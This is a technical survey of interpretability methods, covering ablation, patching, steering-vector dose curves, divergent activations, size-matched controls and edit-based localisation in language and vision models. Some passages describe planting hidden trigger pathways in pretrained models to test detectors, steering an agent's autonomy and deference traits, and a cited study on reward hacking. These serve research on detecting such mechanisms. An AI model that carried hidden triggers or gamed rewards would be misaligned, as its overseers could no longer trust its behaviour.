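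Normalisation also makes the components' scores depend on each other. Scaling the rest of the stream instead of the component gives a slope of −0.384, the exact negative of the component's own slope, because scaling both together doesn't change the output. The rest of the stream writes nothing along the answer direction, yet its score is as large in magnitude as the component's. The negative score is correct, since removing the rest would raise the output from 0.6 to 1. But a component can get a negative score by adding length to the stream, without opposing the answer.

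### Averaging the slope along the path

The slope is 0.75 at s = 0 and 0.384 at s = 1, so measuring it only at s = 1 leaves out other slopes that affect the loss from removal. Averaging the slope over the whole path from 0 to 1 gives exactly 0.6, because the slopes along a path always add up to the total change. Integrated gradients is based on this fact. In practice, researchers average the slope at a few points. In the example, the slopes at s = 0.25 and s = 0.75 are 0.712 and 0.497, which average to 0.604, close to the exact value.

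Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov applied this averaging to circuit discovery in 2024. A model has many more connections than components, and a few backward passes take much less compute than ablating every connection separately. The average estimates the total change between two endpoints, which is the same quantity an ablation measures. Only the separate slopes contain information about the shape of the response between those endpoints.

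### Plateaus

The slope can be close to zero even for a component that the model depends on. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between Anne and Tom, and an earlier component adds 8 to Anne's score before the softmax. The head's attention to Anne is then 1 / (1 + e^(−8s)), where s is the factor that scales the earlier component.

| s | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
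| Attention to Anne | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.9997 | 1.0000 |

Near the natural activation (s = 1), the attention hardly changes with the component's strength. The slope there is 0.0027, while removing the component lowers the attention by 0.4997, about 186 times as much. Halving the component lowers it by less than 0.02, and doubling it has no visible effect. A researcher who used only gradients, mild weakening or amplification would conclude that the component hardly matters, because only strong weakening or removal reveals its effect.

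Averaging slopes fixes the problem only if some of them are measured at low values of s, because 96% of the change happens below s = 0.5. A plateau also limits how much scaling can control the model, because a saturated signal can't be strengthened.

### Interactions grow faster than separate effects

In patching, the response can also be nonlinear because the clean and corrupted runs differ in many components at once. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses causal mediation analysis to show that activation patching's estimate mixes the effect through the patched component with interaction effects, which measure how much that component's effect depends on the state of the others. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, patching either missed components whose importance depends on other components or made them look more important than they are. According to *Right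 Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026), the interaction effects grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations.

A smooth version of the AND circuit shows why distance would matter. Its output is a × b, and both components are 1 in the clean run. In the corrupted run, both are 0, or 0.5 if the corruption is gentler.

| Corrupted values | Loss from corrupting a alone | Gain from restoring a alone | Difference |
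|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Halving the distance that each component moves halves the loss but cuts the difference between the two tests to a quarter, because that difference is the product of the two distances. Restoring component a appears to have no effect under strong corruption, but an effect shows up in both tests under the gentler corruption.

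This is a reason to include small interventions in a patching study, but these are also the interventions whose effects plateaus hide. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn against expecting a simple fix, because changing the estimator or the unit of analysis has its own predictable failures.

### A measured curve for a few attention heads

In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, Floro and Benedetto (2026) measured how a response changes over a wide range of intervention strengths in eight models. One of their questions asks which of two equally experienced presenters a festival should choose to speak on feng shui: a Chinese person, a white American, or either. The benchmark counts the Chinese person as the correct answer. For each of 847 questions, they created a second version that replaces the identity related to the topic with an unrelated one. Binding strength is how much more the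 model favors picking a person over "either" when the related identity is present.

They found two or three heads per model whose attention from the identity to the cultural item distinguished the paired questions. They then blocked that attention to get a replacement output r for each head, and set the head's output to h' = r + s(h − r), where h is its normal output and s ranges from 0 to 3. This scales the effect of that attention and leaves the rest of the head's computation largely unchanged.

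The table gives the percentage change in binding strength from the unaltered model at s = 1. Unlike base models, instruct models have been trained to follow instructions.

| Model | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | −23 | −9 | +8 | +9 |
| Mistral-7B base | −9 | −2 | +13 | +10 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | −13 | −5 | +5 | +7 |
| Gemma-2-9B base | −14 | −6 | +6 | +9 |
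| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | −16 | −5 | +2 | −2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | −14 | −5 | +9 | +2 |
| Nemo-12B Instruct | −12 | −6 | +8 | +11 |
| Nemo-12B base | −17 | −11 | +4 | +3 |

If these responses were linear, the gain at s = 2 would equal the loss at s = 0, and the gain at s = 3 would be twice that. For Mistral Instruct, the gains would be 23 and 46, but the measured gains are 8 and 9. The gain is below the linear value in every model at s = 3, and in every model except the Mistral base model at s = 2. The Mistral base model's gain is still small in absolute terms, because binding is much weaker in the base models (0.04 to 0.19 on this measure, against 0.91 to 3.45 in the Instruct models).

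Between 0 and 1, a straight line is a better approximation. Halving a component's strength causes 22% to 65% of the loss that removing it causes, compared with the 50% a straight line would give. In most of the models the figure is below 50%, so the first half of the weakening does less damage than the second.

Gemma Instruct's curve is very similar to the one in the normalisation example. Doubling the strength gains 38% of what removal loses and tripling it gains 54%, compared with 39% and 52% in the example. This doesn't show that normalisation is the cause, because any mechanism with diminishing returns could produce such a curve.

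The Llama results are the clearest case in which an ablation would mislead. Removing the heads lowers binding by 16% in Llama Instruct and 13% in Gemma Instruct, so they seem about equally important in both models. But tripling the signal strengthens binding in Gemma and slightly weakens it in Llama. Floro and Benedetto suggest that Llama's heads do more to retrieve cultural knowledge than to control whether it is used, and that some of the binding signal travels through paths they didn't find. They did not test this explanation directly.

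They also scaled the signal while the models wrote full answers, and here the wanted and unwanted effects grew at different rates. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on cultural questions and on neutral questions, where the correct answer is "either".

| Model | Questions | s = 0 | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct | Cultural | −4.5 | +2.6 | +2.4 | +3.1 |
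| Mistral Instruct | Neutral | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Llama Instruct | Cultural | −3.5 | +1.3 | +1.3 | +2.2 |
| Llama Instruct | Neutral | +1.2 | −1.0 | −1.7 | −5.0 |

In Mistral, raising s from 2 to 5 increases accuracy on cultural questions by half a point and lowers it on neutral ones by 1.8 points. Removing the signal leaves Mistral's neutral accuracy almost unchanged, so an ablation would not have revealed this drop.

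### A flat curve

A response can also be a straight line because the intervention has no effect. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) studied attention sinks, which are tokens that receive far more attention than others. Removing them can make a language model's output worse. Wu and Summa tested whether image generators need them too, using Stable Diffusion 3, which generates images from text by removing noise in steps.

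One study multiplied the attention to a sink by a factor η, lowered from 1 to 0, and used the CLIP-T score to measure how well each image matched its prompt. The researchers ran this sweep to rule out threshold effects, which full removal alone can't do. The score was about 0.329 without intervention, and they treated changes below 0.002 as negligible.

| η | Change in CLIP-T | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
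| 0.5 | −0.0002 | −0.0023 to +0.0017 |
| 0.25 | −0.0004 | −0.0031 to +0.0017 |
| 0.1 | +0.0009 | −0.0022 to +0.0041 |
| 0.01 | +0.0003 | −0.0023 to +0.0028 |
| 0 | −0.0001 | −0.0034 to +0.0025 |

The averages are flat, but the sweep used only 32 prompts. Every interval extends beyond 0.002 in at least one direction, so the sweep can't rule out effects that Wu and Summa would count as meaningful. Their evidence about full removal is much stronger. On 553 prompts, removing the top sink for each head in one layer changed CLIP-T by −0.0005, with an interval from −0.0017 to +0.0007.

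The sweep may also have suppressed attention to the wrong token. To check that it worked, Wu and Summa measured attention to the first token position, which fell by a factor of 44,000. But they found that this position is the strongest sink less than 0.2% of the time. If the sweep targeted the first position throughout, the flat curve shows the effect of suppressing attention to a token that was rarely the strongest sink.

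The measured effect also depends on the choice of measure, since one measure can stay flat while another changes clearly. Removing the top sink in one layer changed the images noticeably, with an average perceptual distance of 0.19 from the originals, and removing the top five raised this to 0.31. The images' match to the prompt stayed the same. With 10 or 50 sinks masked, a model of human preferences scored the images lower than with the same number of random tokens masked.

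### Strength needs a unit before a curve has a shape

Whether a curve is straight depends on the horizontal axis. Interventions on attention make this easy to see, because a head's attention weights must add up to 1. Suppose a token receives a share *a* of a head's attention and an experimenter multiplies its weight by η before the weights are rescaled. The head's output then moves along the line between its normal value and its value without that token, and the fraction s that remains is:

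s = η / (1 − a + ηa)

Setting η to 0.5 gives s = 0.53 when a = 0.1, so η and s nearly agree, but it gives s = 0.91 when a = 0.9. The strongest sinks in Wu and Summa's middle layer receive about 10% of the attention, so η is a reasonable measure of strength there. For a token that receives most of its head's attention, most of the change would happen close to η = 0.

The effect is less proportional to the strength when a number is added to the attention score before the softmax. In *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026) did this in a model that plans a car's path from camera images. In 50 lane-change scenarios, they added up to 4 to the scores of the image tokens that show the vehicle ahead. On average, the planned path moved by less than a centimetre when they added 0.5 and by about 17 cm when they added 4, and the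 shift grew steadily in between.

Eight times the added score thus produced more than 17 times the displacement, which looks like an accelerating response. But adding λ to a score multiplies the weight by e^λ. If the vehicle's tokens started with 1% of a head's attention, this is how their share would grow:

| Added score | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attention | 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 17% | 36% |

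On these assumed figures, adding 4 to the score changes attention about 54 times as much as adding 0.5. The displacement could therefore accelerate as the added score increases, even if it grows linearly or levels off as attention increases.

Displacement also doesn't show direction. Prasad and colleagues measured it as the average distance between the steered and unsteered paths, which rises whether the steered path shifts left, right, forwards or back, so a steady rise doesn't mean that the path kept shifting the same way. They report that the shifts were mostly along the road at low strengths and, in most scenarios, mostly sideways at the highest strength, so the kind of effect changed along with its size.

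### Steering the whole stream

Curves for steering vectors often look much more dramatic than curves for heads, but the two are not directly comparable. Removing a head takes away only what that head wrote. A steering vector changes the residual stream that all later components read, often at every token position, and can have a much larger norm than the stream itself. Stoehr and colleagues also change many locations together when they vary β, so their curve shows the combined effect rather than the response to any one component.

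Normalisation limits the effect of very large steering vectors. As the vector grows, the normalised stream points more and more in the vector's direction, whatever the prompt. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) cites a proof that this pushes a simplified model's logits towards a limit that doesn't depend on the prompt. A model near that limit can't respond sensibly to its input, so the usual relation between steering strength and effect should break down at some strength.

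Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, measured such curves in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. The model worked through 50 scenarios in which it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. Yap made a steering vector for each of five traits and added it to the stream, usually at one, two or three times its length. Including the unsteered model, there were 36 conditions and 1,800 runs.

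Yap sorts the results into three shapes:

- The autonomy and deference vectors gave an inverted U. At double length, the autonomy vector raised the average number of tool calls other than asking the user from 0.30 to 2.10 per scenario. The effect was about the same at triple length, and above five times the length the model stopped calling tools altogether.
- The tool-use vector made things worse before it made them better. The share of scenarios without any tool call rose from 38% to 58% at double length, then fell to 26% at triple length, where the model mostly searched the web.
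- The persistence and risk vectors only suppressed behaviour. The model asked for help less often but didn't start doing more by itself.

Testing the tool-use vector only at double length would have suggested that it suppresses tool use. The evidence for a sudden transition is weaker, because it comes from a few strengths and 50 scenarios. The fall from 58% to 26% is a difference of 16 scenarios and is unlikely to be noise, but distinguishing a jump from a steep slope would require measurements at strengths between two and three.

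The length of the vector didn't predict when the model would break down. At triple length, the tool-use vector was 12.8 times the typical size of the stream, and the model still called tools in 74% of scenarios. The deference vector at triple length was smaller, at 10.2 times the typical size of the stream, but the model called no tools when Yap applied it at every position. The direction of a change evidently matters as well as its length, so even a well-defined unit of length would not put different vectors on a common scale.

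### Comparing two curves at one strength

Pinto tested whether steering vectors work better in ordinary chat or in agents, where the model works in several steps with tools. The usual summary of such a comparison is the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat, at one chosen strength. A ratio above 1 suggests that the agent setting amplifies the intervention, and a ratio below 1 suggests that the agent setting weakens it.

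Pinto measured whole response curves and recalculated the ratio at different strengths. In all five cases where this was possible, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. It ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 10.05 to 0.84 in one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. Whether an agent amplifies or weakens steering therefore depended on the strength tested.

Most of the difference between the agent and chat curves came from the strength at which they rise, not how high they go. In the Qwen experiment, the agent reached half of the full effect at a strength of 20.6, and chat reached it at 33.0. The ratio of the agent's effect to chat's is therefore large at a strength of 25, which falls between the two midpoints, and close to 1 at much higher strengths, where both curves have levelled off. A sideways shift fitted the data better than a change in height in all five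 cases (four under a stricter analysis), although the curves were not exact copies of each other.

The same problem could affect comparisons between heads. If two heads have S-shaped responses with different midpoints, halving both may make one look far more important than the other, while removing both may make them look equally important. Both results would be correct, but they would depend on the strength of the intervention as well as on the heads.

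Measuring more strengths doesn't help if the researcher fits a curve of the wrong shape. In a further experiment, on OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30 and then fell to −0.005 at 43, after the output had become incoherent. An S-curve fitted to these points had its midpoint at 37.1, where the response was falling, and implied that the agent needed 20.4 more units of strength than chat did. But the measured response first crossed one half at a strength 3.6 units lower for the agent than for chat. Pinto excluded the experiment from the conclusions, although it would have supplied the largest positive shift in the study.

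## Are the altered activations ones the model would produce?

When steering makes a model's output incoherent, as in the OLMo experiment, the model has clearly stopped working normally. But an intervention can also put a model in a state it never reaches on its own while the output still looks sensible. The measured effect may then reveal little about how the model normally arrives at its answers.

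Supporters of each method object that the others create activations the model would not produce. Zeroing, averaging and adding noise can all give a component a value it never outputs, and multiplying an activation by 5 can make it larger than any that later layers received in training. Resampling uses only activations that the component does produce, but they may be inconsistent with the other activations in the run.

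### Unusual values and unusual combinations

Suppose heads A and B both signal which name is right. Each outputs a number within 0.5 of 4 when the answer is Anne, and within 0.5 of −4 when it is Tom, so the two never differ by more than 1. A later component outputs how far the gap between A and B exceeds 1, or 0 if it doesn't, so its output is always 0 on natural sentences. The table shows what happens on a sentence where both heads output 4.

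| Intervention | A and B | Each value normal? | Combination normal? | Later component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 4 | yes | yes | 0 |
| Resample A from a Tom sentence | −4, 4 | yes | no | 7 |
| Zero A | 0, 4 | no | no | 3 |
| Scale A by 0.9 | 3.6, 4 | yes | yes | 0 |
| Scale A by 3 | 12, 4 | no | no | 7 |
| Scale A by −1 | −4, 4 | yes | no | 7 |
| Scale both by −1 | −4, −4 | yes | yes | 0 |

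Resampling uses values the model would produce, but in a combination it would not. It activates the later component more strongly than zeroing does, even though A never outputs zero. If the later component affects the answer, the experiment measures an effect that never occurs in normal use, which Li and Janson would count as spoofing.

Testing A separately requires some mismatch between A and B. The two heads always agree on natural sentences, so natural states alone aren't enough to determine which of them the model relies on. An intervention that preserved every natural combination would have to change both heads together.

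### When scaling leaves the normal range

Scaling an activation h by s changes it by (s − 1)h. If s is close to 1, this change is small compared with h, but it may still be large compared with the normal variation in h. For example, if a neuron outputs only 104 or 96, a factor of 0.9 turns 104 into 93.6, which is outside its range. If another neuron outputs only 4 or −4, a factor of −1 turns each value into the other, so the result is still normal. Large factors are generally more likely to produce abnormal values, and some experiments multiply feature values by up to 15.

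Interventions at partial strength move activations along a straight line, so they can also push activations outside the normal range if natural activations lie on a curve. If natural activations form a circle, the halfway point between two opposite ones is the centre, which is far from all of them. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that steering in a straight line tended to produce predictions that didn't match the target distribution, while steering along the curve of natural activations kept them much closer. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also steers along the curve. But a researcher has to map the curve first, and can't follow it by changing a single scaling factor.

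### Measuring the divergence

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest treatment of the problem, beginning with a geometric argument. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Combining the first neuron's value from (1, 0) with the second neuron's value from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41 from the origin.

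They prove that such swaps always stay within the natural set only if every value of each neuron can occur with every combination of values of the others. Otherwise, enough swaps will eventually create an unnatural state, even though each value in it came from a real run.

They then measured the divergence in language models for three methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs.
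- Sparse autoencoders replace an activation with an approximate reconstruction.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions in an activation encode a variable, then swaps only the part of the activation along those directions.

Their main measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points in one cloud of activations have to travel to turn it into another. Their baseline was the natural activations that each intervention was meant to imitate. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than this baseline was. They didn't measure zeroing or scaling, and they stress that divergence alone doesn't make a method invalid.

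### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, suppose the next step multiplies an activation h by a weight matrix W. If the intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing downstream changes. They call divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the same kind but affects the answer under the intervention.

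In their example, a small circuit sums the outputs of three units and classifies the input as A if the total is positive. Natural A inputs activate either the first unit or the second, and natural B inputs activate none. Adding the mean difference between the classes to one kind of B activation gives a total of 0.5, so the circuit classifies it as A, as intended. But that total comes entirely from the third unit, which no natural input activates. For the other kind of B activation, adding the same vector produces the A classification through the first unit. One intervention can therefore use a normal mechanism on one input and an abnormal one on another.

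Moving the altered activation to the nearest point between natural A activations stops the circuit from answering A. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that divergence caused the answer. This check may be too strict. The nearest point is the average of the two natural A activations, and the circuit doesn't classify that average as A. The check would also reject the B activation that reached the answer through the normal unit.

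An intervention may also appear harmless in every context tested but change the model's answer in another. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, and accept that testing every context is not feasible.

Their proposed remedy for learned interventions, such as DAS, is a training penalty on the distance between the altered activation and the average of natural activations that encode the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without reducing accuracy. In a synthetic task, replacing the usual training objective with the penalty cut the earth mover's distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with either objective. Lower divergence in training also predicted better accuracy on unfamiliar classes. But they warn that reducing divergence makes hidden pathways less likely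 but does not rule them out. The penalty also can't help when a researcher zeroes a head, because that intervention isn't trained.

Whether divergence is a problem also depends on the claim. If a researcher claims only that tripling a head's output changes the answer, the claim holds even if the change occurs through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. But such a mechanism would undermine the claim that the head normally determines the answer.

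*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags patched activations that lie far from the natural distribution. It labels the divergence harmless if the patch's effect is small and pernicious if the effect is large. This rule is convenient but hard to defend, because a patch that works through the normal mechanism should also have a large effect, and a patch with a small effect in one context may have a larger one in another.

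### Testing the detectors on planted pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which interventions work through the wrong mechanism, so nobody can check whether a distance measure detects them. To make this check possible, Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway activates only when the signal along a direction in a later layer exceeds its highest value on any benchmark prompt by a set margin. The models therefore answer the benchmark prompts exactly as before, but an intervention can activate the pathways. Rerunning the intervention with the pathways switched off shows whether its effect depended on them.

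Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions across 928 configurations on models choosing between singular and plural verbs, or between "he" and "she". The interventions included full patches, mean differences at up to five times their normal strength, and DAS swaps at up to four times. They looked for wrong-mechanism successes, in which an intervention produces the intended answer, but not once the pathways are off.

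Three types of planted pathway push at least some units outside their normal range. The fourth spreads its effect over 128 existing neurons and keeps each within its normal range, so only their combination is unusual.

The table shows how well several detectors separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance performance. Each range covers the averages for the four models and two tasks.

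| Detector | What it measures | Units out of range | Only combination unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | distance to the closest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local PCA | distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis | distance from the average, allowing for the natural spread in each direction | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
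| Grant and colleagues' algorithm | effect of adding the unnatural part of the change to other prompts | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Range clamping | effect lost when later neurons must stay in their normal ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Local projection and clamping | effect lost when later layers must also stay near natural combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The first two detectors often scored below chance, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to look more natural than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can trigger a planted pathway, whereas changing the answer through the normal mechanism often takes a larger change. The size of the change needed to trigger a planted pathway depends partly on how strong they made it, so scores below chance may not be typical of real models. Still, the results show that an intervention can produce natural-looking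 activations without working through the normal mechanism.

The last two detectors are Liu and Chen's own. Both rerun the intervention with restrictions on later layers, based on natural runs that gave the same answer, and measure how much of the answer's lead disappears. Range clamping almost reverses the way Liu and Chen built the first three types of pathway, so they treat its high scores there as a sanity check. Unusual combinations are a harder test, which no detector passed consistently. On pronouns in Qwen, range clamping scored 0.39 and local projection 0.48.

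Liu and Chen also applied range clamping to the unaltered models. Among successful patches, mean-difference changes and ordinary DAS swaps, at most 0.8% depended heavily on out-of-range neurons in any model and task. Interventions that an optimiser had to find outside the usual directions were a partial exception. With planted pathways, clamping caught 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that pushed units out of range, but at most 2.6% of those where only the combination of values was unusual. The low rate in the unaltered models therefore suggests that successful interventions rarely depend on unusual values, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they depend on unusual combinations.

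### Would any change of that size do the same?

Another way to test an ablation is to compare it with an arbitrary change of the same size in the same place. Kousar and Zia (2026) did this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process image patches in sequence. They tested three sizes of it on 50,000 images, along with two attention-only models, Swin-T and DeiT-Small.

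Replacing a block's output x with its mean adds the vector Δ = mean − x to the residual stream. The control adds the entries of Δ in shuffled order. For the made-up head that outputs (4, 2) and has a mean of (0, 2), mean ablation adds (−4, 0) and gives (0, 2), while the shuffled control adds (0, −4) and gives (4, −2). Both changes have length 4, but the second has no systematic relation to what the head computed. Kousar and Zia call the difference in damage between the two interventions the content effect.

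The table gives the average loss of accuracy from ablating one block, in percentage points. The content share is the size of the content effects, in either direction, relative to the size of the damage from ablation. It is 0 if the control always does the same damage as the ablation, and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage.

| Model | Average damage | Blocks with a significant content effect | Content share |
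|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 1 of 12 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 2 of 12 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 1 of 15 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 8 of 12 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 7 of 12 | 0.91 |

In MambaVision-T, the most damaging ablation lowered performance by 1.13 points, but the shuffled control lowered it by 1.29. In a standard analysis, the ablation result alone would make that block the most important. Averaged over the model's 12 blocks, the content effect was −0.016 points (90% interval −0.044 to +0.016). The location of a change mattered more. For changes of about the same size relative to the stream, ablating one attention block lowered performance by 0.58 points, while ablating one Mamba block lowered it by 0.08.

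MambaVision is unusual in that removing its blocks one at a time does little damage, but its content share is similar to Swin-T's. DeiT-Small's high share also needs careful interpretation, because its largest content effect is in the opposite direction. In the first layer, the ablation caused a drop of 1.4 points and the control caused a drop of 10.1.

That result shows that a control can be unnatural too. Shuffling may put large values into channels where values are normally small. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second control that reverses the sign of about half the entries of Δ and leaves each entry's size unchanged. In MambaVision-T it gave nearly the same average content effect as shuffling. They also found that a single shuffle can be misleading, since the content effect for Swin-T's first block was 1.65 points with one shuffle and 0.32 averaged over ten.

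When the control does as much damage as the ablation, the ablation's damage is no longer evidence that the block's content matters. The equal damage doesn't show that the content is useless either, because the control leaves the block's output in place and adds a distortion to it. The two kinds of damage could therefore have different causes and be equal by coincidence.

Removing blocks together revealed content that removing them one at a time had not. Ablating all six attention blocks in MambaVision-T reduced performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their separate effects. A control that shuffled each block's change separately reduced it by only 4.2 points. Separate shuffles also stop the changes from reinforcing one another in the stream, so Kousar and Zia repeated the control with the same shuffle for all blocks in a stage. The drop rose to 7.8 points, still well below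 the 20.6 from ablation.

### What counts as a matched control

Removing the same number of parts doesn't always change a model by the same amount. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) compared removing 18 chosen layers from a small Qwen model with removing 18 random ones. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, averaged about 1.75 million after random removal and 268,000 after the chosen removal. At perplexities this high, the models had effectively stopped working, so the ratio is hard to interpret.

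*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares a set of sparse autoencoder features with a control set of other features chosen at random. It adds features to the control set until their combined contribution to the residual stream is nearly as long as that of the original set. The control set may therefore contain more or fewer features than the original.

Matching a random control in length may still not be enough, because models respond more to some directions than to others. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gradually moved one activation towards another and recorded when the output changed fastest. On average, this took about 41 steps when the target was a real activation and about 52 when it was random. A purely random control could therefore make almost any meaningful intervention look special. *Investigating Sensitive Directions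 in GPT-2* (2024) uses a stricter baseline of random directions that match the covariance of natural activations.

The same paper found that the output typically stays almost flat for small changes and then rises more steadily. A comparison at one strength can therefore mislead, as with Pinto's curves. Researchers who vary an intervention's strength should also vary the control's.

### What to report with an intervention

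A researcher should report how large the change is compared with the component's natural variation:

relative size = |h' − h| / typical distance between two natural activations

The two natural activations should come from different inputs, at the same component and a comparable token position. If the typical distance is the root-mean-square distance between such activations, resampling has a relative size of 1 on average and mean ablation about 0.71, for any component. Zeroing and scaling have no fixed relative size. For example, if a neuron outputs 104 on half its inputs and 96 on the other half, the root-mean-square distance is about 5.7, so zeroing an activation of 104 has a relative size of about 18. Unlike the dose of Ahmad and colleagues, this measure needs no partner sentence and works for whole vectors, but it doesn't show which way the activation moved.

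*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) measures the size of the steering push relative to the distribution of unsteered activations and plots the model's behaviour against that size. But it measures the size on only five tasks per setting, rather than on the full experiment used for the behaviour.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared altered activations with clean ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The similarity exceeded 0.99 for steering, patching and added noise, and the paper describes this as well within the natural range. But 90% of natural pairs had a similarity between 0.997 and 1.000, so a value just above 0.99 would be unusual. When natural activations all point in nearly the same direction, the differences between them barely change the cosine similarity, so distances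 relative to the natural spread are more informative.

A better control in the same study compared patching at two adjacent token positions. Patching at the first recovered 24.3% of the model's original confidence, while patching at the second recovered none, although the activations at both positions had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to clean activations before patching. General disruption from unnatural activations is therefore unlikely to explain the recovery at the first position.

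Every intervention needs a control of the same size in the same part of the network, and a random control needs several draws. For a graded intervention, the researcher should report the relative size and the control's effect at each strength, since a factor of 0.9 may stay within the natural range while a factor of 3 does not. If the claim is about the model's normal mechanism, the researcher should also check whether the effect persists when activations in later layers are kept within their natural ranges.

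## Do optimised scales and masks reveal the model or the objective?

Learned interventions need more checking than hand-set ones. When a researcher zeroes a head and the answer changes, nobody has tuned the intervention to produce that change. An optimiser that learns scaling factors, gates or directions keeps adjusting them until the answer changes as required, and nothing in the objective favours the components that the unaltered model uses. Success therefore shows that the chosen components can control the behaviour, but not that they normally do.

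Stoehr and colleagues accept that an effective intervention is necessary but not sufficient for believing that a behaviour depends on a particular location, because interventions elsewhere may work equally well. The best-known evidence dates from 2023 to 2025 and comes from models with at most 7 billion parameters.

### Edits that succeed where the fact is not stored

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared causal tracing with the success of edits to a model's weights. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they traced which MLP layers carried the answer. They then used ROME, an editing method from the same 2022 paper as causal tracing, to make the model give a false answer instead. ROME computes a change to the weights of one MLP layer, and they repeated the edit at nine different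 layers. Their measure of success was:

rewrite score = (probability of the new answer after the edit − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

Tracing was a poor guide to where edits would work best. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

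A ceiling effect may explain part of this. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. This left more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer on a noisy input, as causal tracing itself does.

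They suggest that an edit to one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream. If so, causal tracing estimates where the model carries a fact, while editing shows where a change can override it. On this view, the tracing results may well be correct, but a successful edit does not confirm them.

### Optimal edits at random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied a case where the evidence for localisation had looked strong. Earlier researchers had trained a simple classifier on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned Llama model, to tell truthful answers from false ones. They then took the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers and added to each head's output the average difference between its outputs for truthful and false answers. This made the model more truthful. When Wang and Veitch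 applied the same method to 16 random sets of 16 heads, it worked much less well and often had no noticeable effect.

They then replaced the recipe with an optimised edit. Write o for the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined into one long vector. The edit adds the following to the output of each chosen head h:

change to head h = (a · o) b_h

The learned vector b_h sets the direction of the change, and the learned vector a sets its strength, which varies with the input. Both were trained to make truthful answers more likely than false ones. On the 16 selected heads, the edit worked about as well as fine-tuning the output weights of every head in the model, and it often worked just as well on the random heads. The selected heads' earlier advantage therefore came largely from the earlier method, which used the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the change.

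Editing a single head could also be as effective as fine-tuning. They sampled 24 heads at random and optimised a separate edit for each. Five of these edits were as effective as fine-tuning, and none of the five heads had an accurate classifier. If the sample is representative, somewhere between 90 and 410 of the model's heads could each give this result when edited alone.

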